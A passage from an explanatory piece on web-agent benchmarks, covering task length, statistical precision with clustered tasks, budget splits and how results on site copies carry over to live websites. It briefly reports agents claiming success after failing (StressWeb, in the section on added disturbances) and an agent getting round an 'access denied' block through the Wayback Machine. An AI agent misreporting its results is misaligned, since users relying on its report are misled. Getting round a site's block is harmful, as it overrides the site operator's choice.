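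A task's length depends on how many small tasks go into the summary. The average length rose from 5 steps at the easiest level to 45 at the hardest, while the success rate of the 2025 agents fell from 18% to 4%. The process cost about $0.60 per recorded run. Reviewers judged 91 of 100 sampled tasks feasible and realistic, and said the small tasks followed logically from one another in 90.

But a follow-up can make sense without needing anything from the previous task. After looking up a museum's opening hours, someone might look up a restaurant nearby, which doesn't require knowing the hours. *ToolVerse* (2026) describes a stricter approach for agents that use software tools. It links two tools only if one needs the other's output or has to run after it, and builds long tasks from chains of these links.

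### Adjustable puzzles without a browser

Yang and colleagues control length and difficulty separately in AgentCE-Bench, a set of 324 planning puzzles published in April 2026. In each puzzle, the agent has to fill the empty slots in a partly completed grid of five rows and seven columns, such as a weekly course timetable.

The number of empty slots in the timetable, from 1 to 21, controls the task's length. Each slot has 25 possible courses, and only one is correct. Some of the wrong courses break a rule for that slot, such as a maximum price. Others are decoys, which fit the slot but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. The number of decoys controls the difficulty.

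Without decoys, the agent can fill each slot separately. A puzzle with 21 empty slots then takes more steps than one with a single slot, but each choice is much the same. With decoys, a course that looks right on its own may be wrong because of the other courses in the timetable. Yang and colleagues tested three models on puzzles with 15 empty slots and found that scores fell as they added decoys. The number of empty slots and the number of decoys can vary independently, whereas WebForge's difficulty settings tended to rise together.

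Models with similar scores took very different numbers of steps. On the same puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 134 steps and scored 46.0%, while MiniMax M2 averaged 357 steps and scored 44.1%.

Software generates each puzzle from a completed grid, which supplies the answer and lets the software confirm that every decoy is wrong. The puzzles are stored in ordinary files, with no website to host or reset. This makes them cheap, but a high score shows only that an agent can plan, because the agent never has to read a web page, close a pop-up or recover from a bad click.

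A builder could put the same puzzles on a generated course-registration site and keep both controls. The puzzles would still have known answers, but someone would have to check that the site worked.

### Waiting for something to happen

A task can also be long because the agent has to wait. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten synthetic sites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a job site. A script adds new messages, prices or listings during the task.

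In one task, the agent watches a jobs page, applies for any new position that mentions Kubernetes, and tells the user. This task wouldn't work on a frozen page because no new jobs would appear.

The standard tasks last up to ten minutes, and a speed setting can stretch them to 40 minutes without any new writing. The event never happens in 20 of the tasks, so an agent that eventually claims success regardless of what it sees will fail them.

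Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two tools for waiting. "Sleep" lets the agent pause for a time it chooses, then look at the page again. "Wait for" uses software that monitors the page and queries the model about new changes.

| Maximum task length | Tool | Success rate | Median model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Wait for | 75% | $0.23 |
| 10 minutes | Sleep | 68% | $1.17 |
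| 40 minutes | Wait for | 69% | $0.48 |
| 40 minutes | Sleep | 56% | $4.65 |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only a few seconds at a time, and each new look at the page cost money. On the 40-minute tasks, most of their failures came from giving up before the event happened. The "wait for" agent made a median of six tool calls on the ten-minute tasks, so a task can take a long time but need few actions.

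These tasks still needed human checking. A coding agent wrote the scenarios and software tested them, but Maldaner and colleagues also read every instruction and tried most of the tasks themselves. In one task, the agent being tested had to report any messages about payment failures. Some unrelated messages mentioned a broken checkout page, which an agent could reasonably have taken for a payment failure, so the researchers replaced those messages.

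The timing is also artificial. The target events happen at random times, so an agent can't benefit from knowing, for example, that a company usually posts new jobs on Monday mornings.

### More steps or more dependence

Two invented shopping tasks show the difference between adding steps and making them depend on each other:

- **Price list:** Find the prices of these 20 notebooks and write them in a list.
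- **Printer ink:** Order the cheapest ink cartridge that fits the printer I bought most recently.

The price list might take 40 actions, two for each notebook. Nothing the agent learns about one notebook helps it find the next, and a mistake spoils only one line of the list. The ink order might take ten. The agent has to find the printer in the order history, look up which cartridges fit it, compare their prices and place the order. If it picks the wrong printer, it will probably buy the wrong ink, even if it does everything else correctly.

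The price list is four times as long, but most of the extra length is repetition. With 40 notebooks, an agent would complete the list less often because it would have more chances to make a mistake, even though each price would be no harder to find. Repetitive work can still be worth testing, since people might want an agent to do it, but a lower score on the longer list wouldn't show that the agent is bad at planning.

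Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to tell whether a long task is harder than its parts. They first test the agent on each part separately, starting from a correct state, and multiply the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task. They then compare the prediction with the actual result:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success rate / actual success rate)

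If an agent completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time, its predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four 41% of the time, the residual is zero and the extra length explains the whole drop. If it completes them only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41, so something about doing the repairs together is causing more failures. The residual can't show whether, for example, the agent lost track of the goal or an early repair broke something else.

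Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a coding benchmark where this kind of difference is large. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each fix started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

The steps in automatically generated tasks may depend on each other much less than the step counts suggest. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* describes a test in which agents were told to finish terminal tasks within a fixed number of turns. Of the 296 generated tasks that the main test model could solve, 94% could be finished in three turns or fewer. Models normally took more turns, but they could often have written all the commands at once without reading any output.

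The researchers also used other models' scores to compare the difficulty of human-written terminal tasks. Tasks that needed both many operations and at least two turns were harder than the rest, but tasks with only one of these features were no harder than those with neither.

A turn limit would be less useful for web tasks, because a browser agent usually has to see a page before it can click on anything, so even the price list would take many turns. A better test might be to leave out one step and check whether the next one still works. The same researchers did this with their own generated terminal tasks, which cost about $1.08 each before testing. When they left out the key step in one part, the next part failed in 84% of cases.

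In the shopping examples, skipping one notebook wouldn't affect the other 19, but if the agent skipped the order history, it wouldn't have the information about which printer the ink had to fit.

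## How much precision extra tasks add

A builder can generate thousands of tasks automatically for the price of writing a few dozen by hand. Extra tasks make a measured success rate more precise, but much less so when they resemble tasks already in the benchmark.

### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose an agent would complete half of all the tasks that a benchmark's builders might have written. On the tasks they did write, it could do better or worse by luck. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For *n* independent tasks and a success rate of *p*, it is:

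standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The measured score will fall within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, which here means between about 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score. The usual formula for it assumes that each task is drawn independently at random from a much larger pool, but tasks that share a template or a website aren't independent.

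### Tasks that succeed or fail together

In one WebArena template, the agent must find the walking and driving times between two places. An agent that can't operate the map's route form will probably fail every task made from this template, so a researcher learns little from the second failure.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their usual correction, which dates from 1965, divides the number of answers by a factor that depends on how alike the members of a group are. For a benchmark:

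effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tasks per group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, outcomes within a group are no more alike than outcomes across groups, so every task counts in full. Each group counts as only one task if ρ is 1, because all its tasks succeed or fail together. When groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable approximation for *m*, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026).

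The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for MGSM, a test with 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 versions were treated as independent, and 1.62 points when the translations of each question were grouped together.

### Three benchmarks compared

The table applies the formulas to three benchmarks at a success rate of 50%, using assumed values of ρ. The benchmark in the last row is about the size of the one Huang and colleagues generated, though they used slightly more than 50 sites.

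| Benchmark | Tasks | Groups | Assumed ρ | Effective number of tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, all tasks independent | 812 | none | 0 | 812 | 1.75 points |
| WebArena, grouped by template | 812 | 241 templates | 0.5 | about 370 | 2.6 points |
| WebArena-Pro, all tasks independent | 300 | none | 0 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| Generated tasks, grouped by site | 5,000 | 50 sites | 0.05 | about 840 | 1.7 points |

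The generated set has about 17 times as many tasks as WebArena-Pro, but its standard error is only 40% smaller. That standard error also depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the 5,000 tasks would give only as much precision as about 240 independent tasks, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

The table favours the hand-built benchmarks, because only the last row allows for similarity between tasks on the same site. That is fine for measuring how well an agent uses WebArena's six applications, but an estimate of how well it uses websites in general should treat the sites as a sample too. With ρ = 0.05 within sites for all three benchmarks, WebArena would be equivalent to about 105 independent tasks, WebArena-Pro to about 176 and the generated set still to 840. The standard errors would be 4.9, 3.8 and 1.7 points.

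As the number of tasks per site grows, the effective number of tasks approaches a ceiling equal to the number of sites divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.05, WebArena's six applications could never give more precision than 120 independent tasks, however many tasks they had.

Even these corrected errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups. In a simulation with 12 groups in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, 95% intervals calculated by a common method contained the true value only 91% of the time. WebArena has only six sites to use as groups.

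### How similar outcomes are in practice

Web-agent researchers rarely publish ρ, but some of their results give an idea of it. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 33 types of task in ServiceNow's software, with ten versions of each type that differ only in their records and values. A web agent using GPT-5.4 completed 69.4% of the 330 tasks. If the outcomes were independent, it would have completed all ten versions of about 3% of the types (0.694¹⁰). It actually did so for five of the 33 types (15.2%).

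That implies a ρ of roughly 0.2, assuming that success rates across types follow a beta distribution. With only five types, ρ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4. If it is 0.2, the 330 tasks give about as much precision as 118 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 4.2. Bechard and colleagues used the formula for independent tasks, so their published standard errors are probably too small.

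Older results from WebArena show that ρ within templates is well below 1. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 templates they examined. The table's assumed value of 0.5 is therefore possible but may be too high.

Kerboua and colleagues report WebArena-Pro scores for six domains, such as communication and travel. A standard calculation from those scores gives a ρ between about 0 and 0.03 for the five coding-agent set-ups. But each domain contains several sites, and scores can differ much more between sites than between domains. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 completed 77% of the tasks on the video site and 31% on the music site, which are in the same domain. Those two sites alone would suggest a ρ of about 0.3, but two sites are far too few for a reliable estimate.

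In other kinds of benchmark, ρ covers almost the whole range. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked agents to modify games in Roblox Studio and found almost no similarity among tasks set in the same game. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, the average ρ among questions built from the same rule was 0.896, so its thousands of questions gave only as much precision as about 130 independent ones.

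Ignoring how tasks are grouped can make a weak result look solid. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares AI systems on 80 data-analysis tasks from ten template families. One system led a larger model by 23.7 points, and the lead looked statistically clear if the tasks were treated as independent. When the calculation grouped them by family, the 95% interval ran from −12.5 to 56.2 points, so the lead could have been chance. Even that interval is unreliable, because ten families are too few.

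### Comparing two agents

Researchers often care more about the difference between two agents than about either score. If both attempt the same tasks, some of the luck cancels out, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing the agents task by task. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two agents' standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results on the same tasks.

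Comparing agents task by task can separate those whose overall scores look indistinguishable. Turkel and colleagues tested 13 models on 84 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. The 95% intervals around the models' scores overlapped for every pair, but the task-by-task comparison showed a difference in 34 of the 78 pairs. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 15 of those differences remained.

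Codex and Claude Code lead WebArena-Pro, each scoring 1.6 points above OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' scores, the difference between OpenCode's score and either leader's also has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Dividing a budget between sites and tasks

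Each additional task on a site adds less precision than the one before. With ρ = 0.05, the eleventh task on a site is worth about 0.44 of an independent task, and the 101st is worth about 0.03. The first task on a new site is worth about one independent task, but the builder also has to pay for the site.

If a site costs *S* and each task costs *T*, including checking, the number of tasks per site that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is:

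best m = √((S / T) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

Once a benchmark has more tasks per site than this, it is better to spend on a new site than on more tasks for existing sites. The table uses ρ = 0.05 throughout, with illustrative costs of four working weeks to build a site by hand and $5 for a person to check a generated task.

| Type of benchmark | Cost of a site | Cost of a task | Best number of tasks per site |
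|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built sites, short tasks | 160 hours | 0.6 hours | 71 |
| Hand-built sites, long tasks | 160 hours | 8 hours | 19 |
| Recorded sites | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 6 |
| Generated sites, tasks checked by a person | $2 | $5 | 3 |
| Generated sites, unchecked tasks | $2 | $0.10 | 19 |

The best split between sites and tasks depends only on the ratio of the cost of a site to the cost of a task. It is therefore the same for long hand-written tasks and unchecked generated ones, although the hand-written benchmark costs thousands of times as much. Longer tasks shift the best split towards more sites, because each site costs less relative to the tasks on it.

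When each site takes weeks to build, how a team splits its time between sites and tasks makes a moderate difference to precision. If each task takes eight hours, a team with 3,200 hours could build ten sites with 20 tasks each, for a standard error of 4.9 points. In the same time, it could build five sites with 60 tasks each, but the standard error would be 5.7 points despite the 100 extra tasks.

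How a builder splits the budget between sites and tasks matters much more when sites cost two dollars. With $5,100, a builder could generate 300 sites and check three tasks on each. Those 900 tasks would give about as much precision as 820 independent ones, nearly matching the precision of the 5,000 tasks on 50 sites. The same money would pay for about 1,000 checked tasks on ten sites, but those would give only as much precision as about 170 independent ones.

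Some builders already use many sites. The newer collection in *WebAnything* (2026) has 6,812 tasks on 229 sites, usually 30 per site. If ρ were 0.05, it would give the same precision as about 2,800 independent tasks, more than three times the equivalent for the 5,000 tasks on 50 sites. However, its builders intend it for training agents rather than testing them.

With ρ = 0.05, WebArena's ratio of about 135 tasks per application would be the best split between sites and tasks only if a site cost about 960 times as much as a task. But its builders may have had other reasons to write so many tasks, such as comparing different kinds of task on one application.

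Running the same task again also reduces the error, but by less than adding a new task. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents, repeated attempts at the same task had a correlation (ρ) of 0.48. At that correlation, five attempts at one task would be worth about as much as single attempts at 1.7 tasks. Repeated attempts can still be good value for long hand-written tasks, because another attempt usually costs far less than writing a new task.

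### Errors that extra tasks don't remove

The standard error covers only the luck of which tasks the builders happened to include and how the agent happened to perform on them. A benchmark can also be biased, meaning that its scores are consistently too high or too low. The typical total error combines the two:

total error = √(standard error² + bias²)

If WebArena has a standard error of 2.6 points and its checkers lower an agent's score by 7 points, as Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite, the total error is about 7.5 points. Using four times as many templates would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, but the total error only to about 7.1. Repairing the checkers would help far more. *WebArena Verified* reports that its repairs reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the one agent it tested.

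Extra tasks can make a biased score more misleading, because they make it look more certain without correcting the bias. Huang and colleagues' human check suggested that 13% of their stored answers are wrong. If so, an agent that answered every question correctly would score about 87%, whether there were 500 tasks or 50,000.

Shared templates can also bias comparisons between agents when one of them has trained on similar tasks. *MAG* (2026) trained models on some of WebArena's tasks and tested them on 174 others, 159 of which shared a template with a training task. One trained model completed 13.8% of those 159 tasks and one of the 15 with new templates. Fifteen tasks are too few to be sure that the model does worse on new templates, but adding more tasks from familiar templates wouldn't show whether it had learned anything more general.

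An unrepresentative set of websites has a similar effect. The budget calculation treats 300 generated sites as independent draws, but sites written by one language model can share the same patterns, and adding more sites from that model would probably not fix this.

Generated sites may also be too easy if they contain little beyond what the task needs. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents in a large simulated company with agents in small environments that experts built around particular tasks. Agents did better in the small environments on seven of the eight tasks. They failed to reach necessary evidence 63 times in the small environments and 175 times in the full company. Adding a thousand more small environments would make the score more precise, but it would still measure performance on easier work.

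## Live websites and whether results on copies carry over to them

Adding tasks and sites makes a score more precise, but a precise score on copies is useful only if agents do about as well on real websites. Copies leave out much of what agents encounter on live sites. But live sites have their own problems, and some tasks can hardly be tested on them.

### What copies leave out

An agent comparing hotel prices on the live web encounters prices that change during the day, pop-up offers, and sites that block bots. WebArena's shopping site has none of these. The builder of a self-hosted or generated site can add pop-ups, but has to decide which ones to include and how often they appear. A recording repeats whatever the site sent on the day it was recorded.

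Live sites also respond differently to different visitors. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries on 104 live tasks. It completed 16.5% of them when run from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. Repeated runs from the United States varied by about two points, so the low British score probably wasn't due to chance.

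When Chae and colleagues tested their agents with a set of 300 tasks on live websites, they left out 80 because the sites blocked web agents.

Agents can sometimes get round a blocked or broken page because the rest of the internet is still available. In Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded to an "access denied" error by opening an old version of the page in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection. In 23 runs, GPT-5.4 responded to a product page that failed to load properly by opening the page's source code and finding the stock and sizes there. An agent on a set of self-hosted sites can't visit a site that the builder didn't include.

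Logins are an exception, because live benchmarks usually lack them too. Pan's team and Jang and colleagues both removed tasks that required a login, so a self-hosted site with a test account covers such tasks better than either of their benchmarks.

### Odysseys and its browsing histories

Jang and colleagues based their 200 long tasks on what people do online. They recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, whose Chrome browsers had grouped their browsing history into "journeys", such as a search for a hotel. Participants described what each journey was for, which gave the researchers 2,380 examples.

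Many descriptions didn't match the pages. For example, someone might write "find a good laptop" when the history showed only one product page. Only 696 of the journeys (29.2%) remained after a language model and the researchers had checked them.

Most of these journeys were short, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into 90 longer tasks. Its instructions required at least 30% of the steps to depend on an earlier result, so the parts of a task can still have little to do with each other, as in the Brussels sprouts task. It created another 80 tasks by expanding single journeys. For example, a lookup of one New York bagel shop's prices could become a comparison of several popular shops. The researchers wrote the other 30 tasks from their own needs. A language model therefore composed 170 of the 200 tasks, although their subjects came from real browsing.

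The results depend heavily on how many steps the agent is allowed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, fully completed 44.5% of tasks within 100 steps. With a limit of 200, it completed 59.5% by step 150 and 76.5% by the end. Many of the tasks it failed at 100 steps were ones it could have completed with more steps.

The step limit also changes the comparison between models. On 76 of the hard tasks, Qwen3.5-9B completed 1.3% within 100 steps and no more within 200. Opus completed about 10% within 100 steps and 65% within 200, so doubling the limit increased its lead from about 9 points to more than 60.

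More steps didn't fix every failure. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May, looked through baseball games, and ran out of steps before writing the plan.

Jang and colleagues also measure efficiency:

trajectory efficiency = average over all tasks of (share of criteria met / number of steps)

GPT-5.4 had the highest efficiency at 1.15%, or about one percentage point of credit per step, and Opus scored 1.06%. But this measure can favour an agent that does the easy parts and stops. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.12%, ahead of Opus, although it fully completed only 10.5% of tasks. The measure also counts steps instead of actions, which helps GPT-5.4 because it usually fits about two actions into a step. Separate figures for success rates and running costs would be easier to interpret.

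All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so current agents would probably do better.

### From customer requests to usable tasks

Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, has a much larger source of real tasks in its customers' requests. *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* (Yue, 2026) describes how the company turns these requests into tasks for training and testing.

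| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Merging similar requests | About 10 million distinct tasks, from several hundred million requests |
| Checking suitability | About 13% of a sample of those tasks |
| Removing personal data | About 93% of the suitable tasks |
| Trying the tasks with agents | A little over 40% of the tasks tried |
| Reviewing the scoring | 80% of the tasks with finished rubrics |

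Multiplying these shares together leaves about four in every 100 distinct tasks. Many real requests are too easy, too vague or impossible, and others would change something on a live site.

A small model can find suitable tasks cheaply, for about $20 per thousand. Employees labelled 900 tasks by hand, and an AI agent used those labels to write the model's prompt. The model's labels matched the employees' on 81% of tasks that the agent hadn't seen.

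The later stages take more work. Agents attempt each task up to eight times to judge its difficulty. Nine models then make two attempts at each task that passes, and another agent studies all 18 runs before writing the rubric. That agent also checks the facts on the live site and records the date of each check. Yue gives no price for these stages.

According to Yue, leading models fully complete fewer than 10% of the final tasks. But the company removed the easy tasks, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents fail ordinary customers.

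Yue also writes that synthetic clones "strip out the properties that make the live web hard". That may be right, but a company with a large collection of live tasks has a commercial reason to say so, and Yue gives no scores from clones for comparison.

### Tasks that expire

According to Yue, out-of-date requests are the main reason tasks become impossible. Mind2Web is one published benchmark with this problem, though later researchers have counted its expired tasks differently.

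About a year after Mind2Web was released, Pan and colleagues checked 780 of its tasks on the live sites and found that 96 (12%) had completely expired. They had already left out tasks that mentioned particular dates or times, so the expired share of the whole collection was probably higher.

A year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated recorded route. This appears to be the source of *WebForge*'s statement that nearly half had expired, but a task with an outdated route may still be possible, for example if a shop has moved its returns page to another menu. The share that had expired was therefore below 47%.

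Pan and colleagues tracked the upkeep of Mind2Web-Live, their set of 542 tasks on live websites. Over three months, seven tasks expired and the recorded routes for 11 more changed. Software replayed the recorded actions to find the problems, and each repair took about half as much human work as preparing the task originally.

Those 18 tasks are 3.3% of the set, which would be about 13% in a year. Longer tasks would probably break more often. Suppose a task has five parts on different sites, and each part is as likely to break in a given quarter as one of these short tasks. The chance that the task needs repair within a year is:

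1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰ = 49%

If a long task takes eight hours to write and four to repair, a benchmark of 200 such tasks would need nearly 400 hours of repairs a year. This estimate is rough because some sites change much more often than others. Jang and colleagues reduce the need for repairs by using phrases such as "for a future trip" instead of dates that will pass.

Comparing a new agent fairly with an older one can also mean running both again. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists what it cost to run agents on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' 300-task live benchmark. One run cost $171 for an agent using GPT-5 and $1,610 for the most expensive agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating all ten listed runs would cost about $6,700.

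Some live tasks break even when their answers stay the same. The questions in AssistantBench have answers that shouldn't change over time, but an agent still has to find them on the live web. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, broken tasks caused 21.7% of the failures recorded on AssistantBench. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, then a CAPTCHA from Google.

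That percentage comes from only five of 23 runs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. None of WebArena's wrong verdicts in the same audit came from broken tasks. In this small sample, hosting the sites locally avoided errors from broken tasks but not from faulty checkers.

Benchmark builders have to decide how to score a blocked agent. Dong and colleagues call the task broken, while Jang and colleagues tell their judge to record a failure. Recording a failure is closer to what a user experiences, since the work doesn't get done. But it can also lower an agent's score because of where the tester's computer is, as the different results from Britain and Singapore suggest.

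### Purchases, posts and other permanent actions

Testing five agents three times each on 100 shopping tasks would produce up to 1,500 orders. Resetting WebArena's shop removes them, but on a live shop someone has to pay for or cancel them, and they may reduce the stock available to other customers. Test posts on a real forum would waste its members' time and could get the account banned.

This is why Browser Use excludes tasks that make purchases or submit forms. Pan and colleagues avoid all irreversible actions. Jang and colleagues ask agents to browse, search, compare and sometimes add items to a cart, but not to buy them.

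A live site may also lack the right starting state. WebArena's shopper comes with an order history, but an account on a real shop would have one only after someone had placed real orders.

Testing on real phones has raised the same difficulties. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulator for phone apps, selected 67 of its tasks to repeat on a real phone, along with others that agents always failed. Eight of the 67 proved unsuitable. Four would have made permanent changes or used something up, and four needed a history that the real phone couldn't reproduce, such as past meetings.

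Checking results is also harder on live websites, because the evidence is usually what appeared on the screen. Xue and colleagues built a model judge that lists a task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. Its best version agreed with people 87% of the time. A test order on WebArena is easier to undo and check, so a copy is often the better test for tasks like placing an order.

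### From 90% to 30%

In early 2025, the developers of several agents reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, and people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored about 30%, including Browser Use's agent, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

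The difference came mainly from the tasks and the scoring. Both benchmarks use live sites, so it does not prove that agents fail when they move from copies to live sites.

WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks need little navigation. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It completed 51% of a WebVoyager sample and 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample. WebVoyager's automatic judge also often accepted answers that an agent had made up.

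The scores on easy tasks support this explanation. On Online-Mind2Web tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, Claude scored 90.4% and Operator 83.1% across a wide range of live sites.

The choice of tasks also explained much of the change in WARC-Bench's scores. To measure how copying a site affects scores, researchers have to use the same tasks on the live site and the copy.

### What training on copies shows

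Better evidence for generated sites comes from models that improved on live sites after being trained on generated ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 600 tasks from their generated sites, and Chae and colleagues trained two on copies of real sites. Both teams then tested their models on Online-Mind2Web, though Chae's team used only the 220 tasks left after it removed blocked sites.

| Model | Live tasks, before and after training | Other benchmark, before and after training |
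|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 23.0% to 28.7% | OSWorld: 24.5% to 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (Chae and colleagues) | 13.2% to 20.5% | WebArena-Lite: 7.9% to 13.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Chae and colleagues) | 11.4% to 24.5% | WebArena-Lite: 3.0% to 12.7% |

Chae and colleagues kept the test websites out of training, so the models can't have gained by memorising those sites. Training on copies helped the models on websites they hadn't trained on.

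The gains may not depend on using copies. Training on a collection of existing agent data raised the Llama model to 24.1%, almost the same score as training on copies. But Chae and colleagues suggest that this data overlaps with the test, and training on it made their Qwen model slightly worse. Agents can also train directly on live sites. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites, and its success rate on unfamiliar sites rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. The models and tests differ too much to say which kind of training works better.

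The results for long tasks are mixed. On the hard live tasks, which take a person at least 11 steps, training raised the Llama model's score from zero to 14.0% but lowered Qwen's from 11.6% to 7.0%. There are few hard tasks, so either change could be partly luck.

Useful training also doesn't prove that scores on the training sites are a good measure of performance on live ones. Zhang and colleagues' model gained more on OSWorld, which tests desktop programs such as office software and media players, than on live websites, yet a generated bookshop doesn't measure how well an agent uses a media player. The model seems to have picked up general habits. For example, it gave up on a language menu partway through the list before training, but afterwards it kept scrolling and searching until it found Arabic.

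Training can also work despite flaws that would make a test unreliable. Chae and colleagues' models learned from checkers that were right only 76% of the time, which would be too inaccurate for comparing similar agents.

Chae and colleagues argue that copied websites differ from real ones much less than robot simulations differ from the physical world. Their evidence is that agents improved on WebArena's sites after training on copies of them, but WebArena's sites are themselves copies. Similarly, WARC-Bench's correlation with WebArena compares recordings with self-hosted sites, so it can't show how well either predicts results on the live web.

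### Adding trouble to a clean site

Another way to study the gap between copies and live sites is to start with a reliable copy and make it less reliable. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten websites with 149 tasks for *StressWeb*, and people checked and corrected the sites. Eight models attempted every task on the clean sites and under six kinds of disturbance. An agent's score is the share of intermediate and final checks it passed.

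| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean site | 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Clicks and text entries that sometimes fail | 46% |
| Shifted, resized or rotated elements | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with instructions | 31% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, without instructions | 26% |

Computer science graduate students scored 100% in every condition, though pop-ups raised their average number of steps from 7.0 to 9.7. The disturbances made agents fail much more often.

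A clean copy can therefore make agents look more reliable than they are, but the size of the drop depends on the researchers' choices. They set clicks and text entries to fail 35% of the time, which would be unusually bad for a real shop. Few websites require a double click to follow a link. The researchers also describe the disturbances as simplified versions of what happens online, and they tested each one separately. The 11-point drop with pop-ups isn't an estimate of how much scores would fall on live sites.

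The order of the models changed less than their scores. The same three models led on the clean sites and on the sites with pop-ups, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.90. GPT-5.2 fell the most in rank, from fourth to sixth. With unexplained double clicks, the correlation was 0.73. A clean copy might therefore be good enough for choosing between two agents with very different scores, even if it overstates how often each would succeed.

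*StressWeb* also found that agents often reported success when they had failed. Under the worst disturbance, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. This matters more outside a test, because a user on a live site without a checker might have only the agent's report to go on.

### The same tasks on a site and its copy

The most direct test of whether results on copies carry over would be to give the same agents the same tasks on a live site and on its copy. Pan and colleagues came close to this in 2024, when they tested three models on 40 tasks using both Mind2Web's saved pages and the live sites.

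| Model | Correct steps, saved pages | Milestones reached, live sites | Whole tasks completed, saved pages | Whole tasks completed, live sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% | 2.5% | 10.0% |

MindAct, which had been trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, ranked first on saved pages but last on live sites. That is a good reason to distrust the saved-page scores, but only the live test let models take their own route, and each model completed only one to four tasks. The saved pages also didn't respond to the agent, so the result is weak evidence about WARC replay or generated sites, which do respond.

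Phone apps provide a closer comparison. *Trace2World* (2026) rebuilds apps from recordings of people using them. It tested the same agent on 100 matched tasks across 20 apps, in the rebuilt versions and on a real device, before and after training.

| | Success in rebuilt apps | Success on real device | Tasks with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3% | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| After training | 65.0% | 58.7% | 85.0% |

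The rebuilt apps overstated success by four to six points, but they showed most of the real improvement from training. The 85% agreement on individual tasks is weaker than it looks, because two tests with these success rates would agree on about 53% of tasks by chance. After training, the agent passed 10.7% of tasks only in the rebuilt apps and 4.3% only on the device. Some of this disagreement would probably also appear between two runs on the same device.

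These results are encouraging for copies, but they come from one system's apps, and websites block bots and link to other sites more often than apps do.

A similar test for websites could cost about $6,000 in agent runs, plus the work of preparing the tasks and copies. If an agent's results differed on 15% of tasks, as they did in that test after training, about 240 tasks would be enough to detect a five-point gap between a site and its copy. Running five agents once on both versions of each task would take 2,400 runs, and Jang and colleagues paid $2.50 for a 100-step run. The agents would have to attempt both versions at about the same time, before the live site changed.

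The test would still have to leave out most purchases and posts. Copies are most useful for those tasks, but it is also hardest to check whether results on those tasks carry over to live websites.
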